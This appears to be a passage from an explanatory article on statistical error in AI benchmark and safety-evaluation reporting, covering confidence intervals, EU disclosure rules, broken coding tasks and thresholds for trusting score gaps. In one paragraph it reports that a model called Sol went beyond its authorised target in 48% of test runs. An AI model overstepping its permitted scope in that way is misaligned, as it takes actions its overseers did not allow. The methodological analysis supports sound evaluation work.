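Measurement error can affect whether a model needs outside evaluation. The European Commission exempts a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Weak elicitation of the new model would make this condition easier to meet. Under the Code, developers should therefore include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model.

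Regulators see more of the evidence than the public does. Under the Code, developers tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 6% of attempts had failed for technical reasons, five samples would include such a failure only about 27% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a summary with high-level descriptions of the results.

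### What developers and leaderboards publish

OpenAI's April 2025 *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives 95% intervals for the share of problems the models solve on one attempt. OpenAI calculated them by resampling the attempts at each problem, and cautioned that this can produce "overly tight confidence intervals", especially when there are few attempts and a model almost always passes or almost always fails. In the extreme case, a model has no randomness and every rerun gives the same score, as with the two models in Wang's example.

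*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), an engineering article from the job site Indeed, compares five resampling methods in simulations and recommends resampling the inputs, which correspond to the problems here.

Some behaviour rates come with even less information. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares how often Sol and Astra went beyond their authorised target (48% and 0%) without giving the number of runs beside the figures. Zero violations in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. The announcement also states that Sol's test ran "without production safeguards" but doesn't state whether Astra's did, so a reader has to assume that OpenAI tested both models in the same way.

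The table compares these two publications with two results from earlier sections. They are prominent examples and may not represent reporting practice in general.

| Published result | Interval | What the interval counts | Settings given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card for o3 and o4-mini | 95% | Variation between attempts at the same problems | For hacking tests: attempts, operating system and tools |
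| Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard | Yes | Rerun noise | Recommended processing power and memory for each task |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | None | – | Harness, reasoning effort and cost |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra staying within its target | None beside the figures | – | Safeguards off, stated for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Neither interval accounts for variation from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 does the most to publish resource settings, but Anthropic's trouble with memory limits showed that benchmarks also need to specify how to enforce those limits.

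Developers also differ in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published information against the EU Code's appendix on elicitation. One entry lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results for five attempts in tests of chemical and biological risks. These disclosures show what a developer tried, but readers also need to know whether the score was still rising when the developer stopped.

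A published result can also change. In September 2026, OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and reported the results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who quotes a figure from the card should therefore give the date and the version of the test.

### Five checks for a published score

A reader who has only the published report can work through these checks in order:

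1. Find out what varied in the interval. If the report doesn't explain, compare its margin with the usual formula. For a model that solves half of 89 tasks, the formula gives about 10 points either way for a single run. Even unlimited reruns would leave a margin of about 6 points if the tasks ranged evenly from impossible to certain. A printed margin of 2 points therefore almost certainly leaves out the choice of tasks.
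2. Check whether the compared models shared a configuration. The most important settings to match are the harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts, resource limits and safeguards. If they differ, the reader can still use each score for its own configuration, but shouldn't treat the gap as a difference between the models.
3. Count the tasks that failed for technical reasons. A total such as 477 tasks in a 500-task benchmark is a clue that some are missing. If 6% of the lower-scoring model's attempts crashed and it trails by 4 points, the crashes alone could explain the gap.
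4. Find out how the evaluator chose the configuration. A score from the best of 20 configurations needs a fresh test. The number of attempts matters as well. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises within 12 attempts. If every exercise had the same 7% chance of success per attempt, 12 attempts would solve 58% of them.
5. See whether anyone else reproduced the number. A second team using the same code can catch a copying error or a lucky run. A team with its own code and machines can also expose effects of the setup, as Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench did for memory limits.

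If the report doesn't contain the answers, the reader can ask the evaluator for the item-level results and logs. Until they arrive, it's safest to treat the score as one result under a partly unknown configuration.

### Faulty tasks can survive all five checks

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The usual margin of error for 80.3% is 2.9 points, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

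OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

The faults push the score in both directions. Some tests reject correct repairs because they require details that are not in the instructions. Others check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The model scored 80.3%, so it failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 10% of the full set. Its score on the sound tasks could be from about 72% to 100%.

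A second laboratory would probably get a similar score with the same tasks and tests. To find this kind of error, someone has to read the tasks and check whether the tests match the instructions.

### When to doubt a gap of less than 3 points

Anthropic advises doubting leads of under 3 points on agentic coding evaluations until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. This advice is based mainly on its experiment with resource limits. The company adds that simple confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points before any hardware effect.

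Those simple intervals require a lot of data. A margin of 2 points on a score near 50% takes about 2,400 independent attempts, or 27 for each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and that margin still wouldn't account for the choice of tasks. Three points is therefore a rough warning level for hardware differences, and a larger gap may still be due to chance or to the harness. For comparisons in a single harness, Messing's estimate of harness effects puts the threshold at nearly 10 points.

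The figure doesn't carry over to other benchmarks because their sources of error differ. In a multiple-choice test, the model runs no programs, so a container's memory limit has no effect, but answer extraction might. On a test as short as GPQA-Diamond, chance can easily produce a gap of more than 3 points between single runs. On a test with 10,000 questions and matched settings, a 2-point gap between models scoring around 80% would be well beyond chance. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at the same reasoning effort.

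A reader can set a threshold for another benchmark with

threshold = 1.96 × SE(gap) + d,

where d is the largest amount by which unmatched settings could plausibly favour one model over the other. With an invented standard error of 1.5 points and a d of 2, the threshold is 4.9 points. If the evaluator documents the settings, the reader can estimate d more accurately, but the bias itself remains. Rerunning both models with matched settings removes the bias from those settings and lowers the threshold to 2.9 points.
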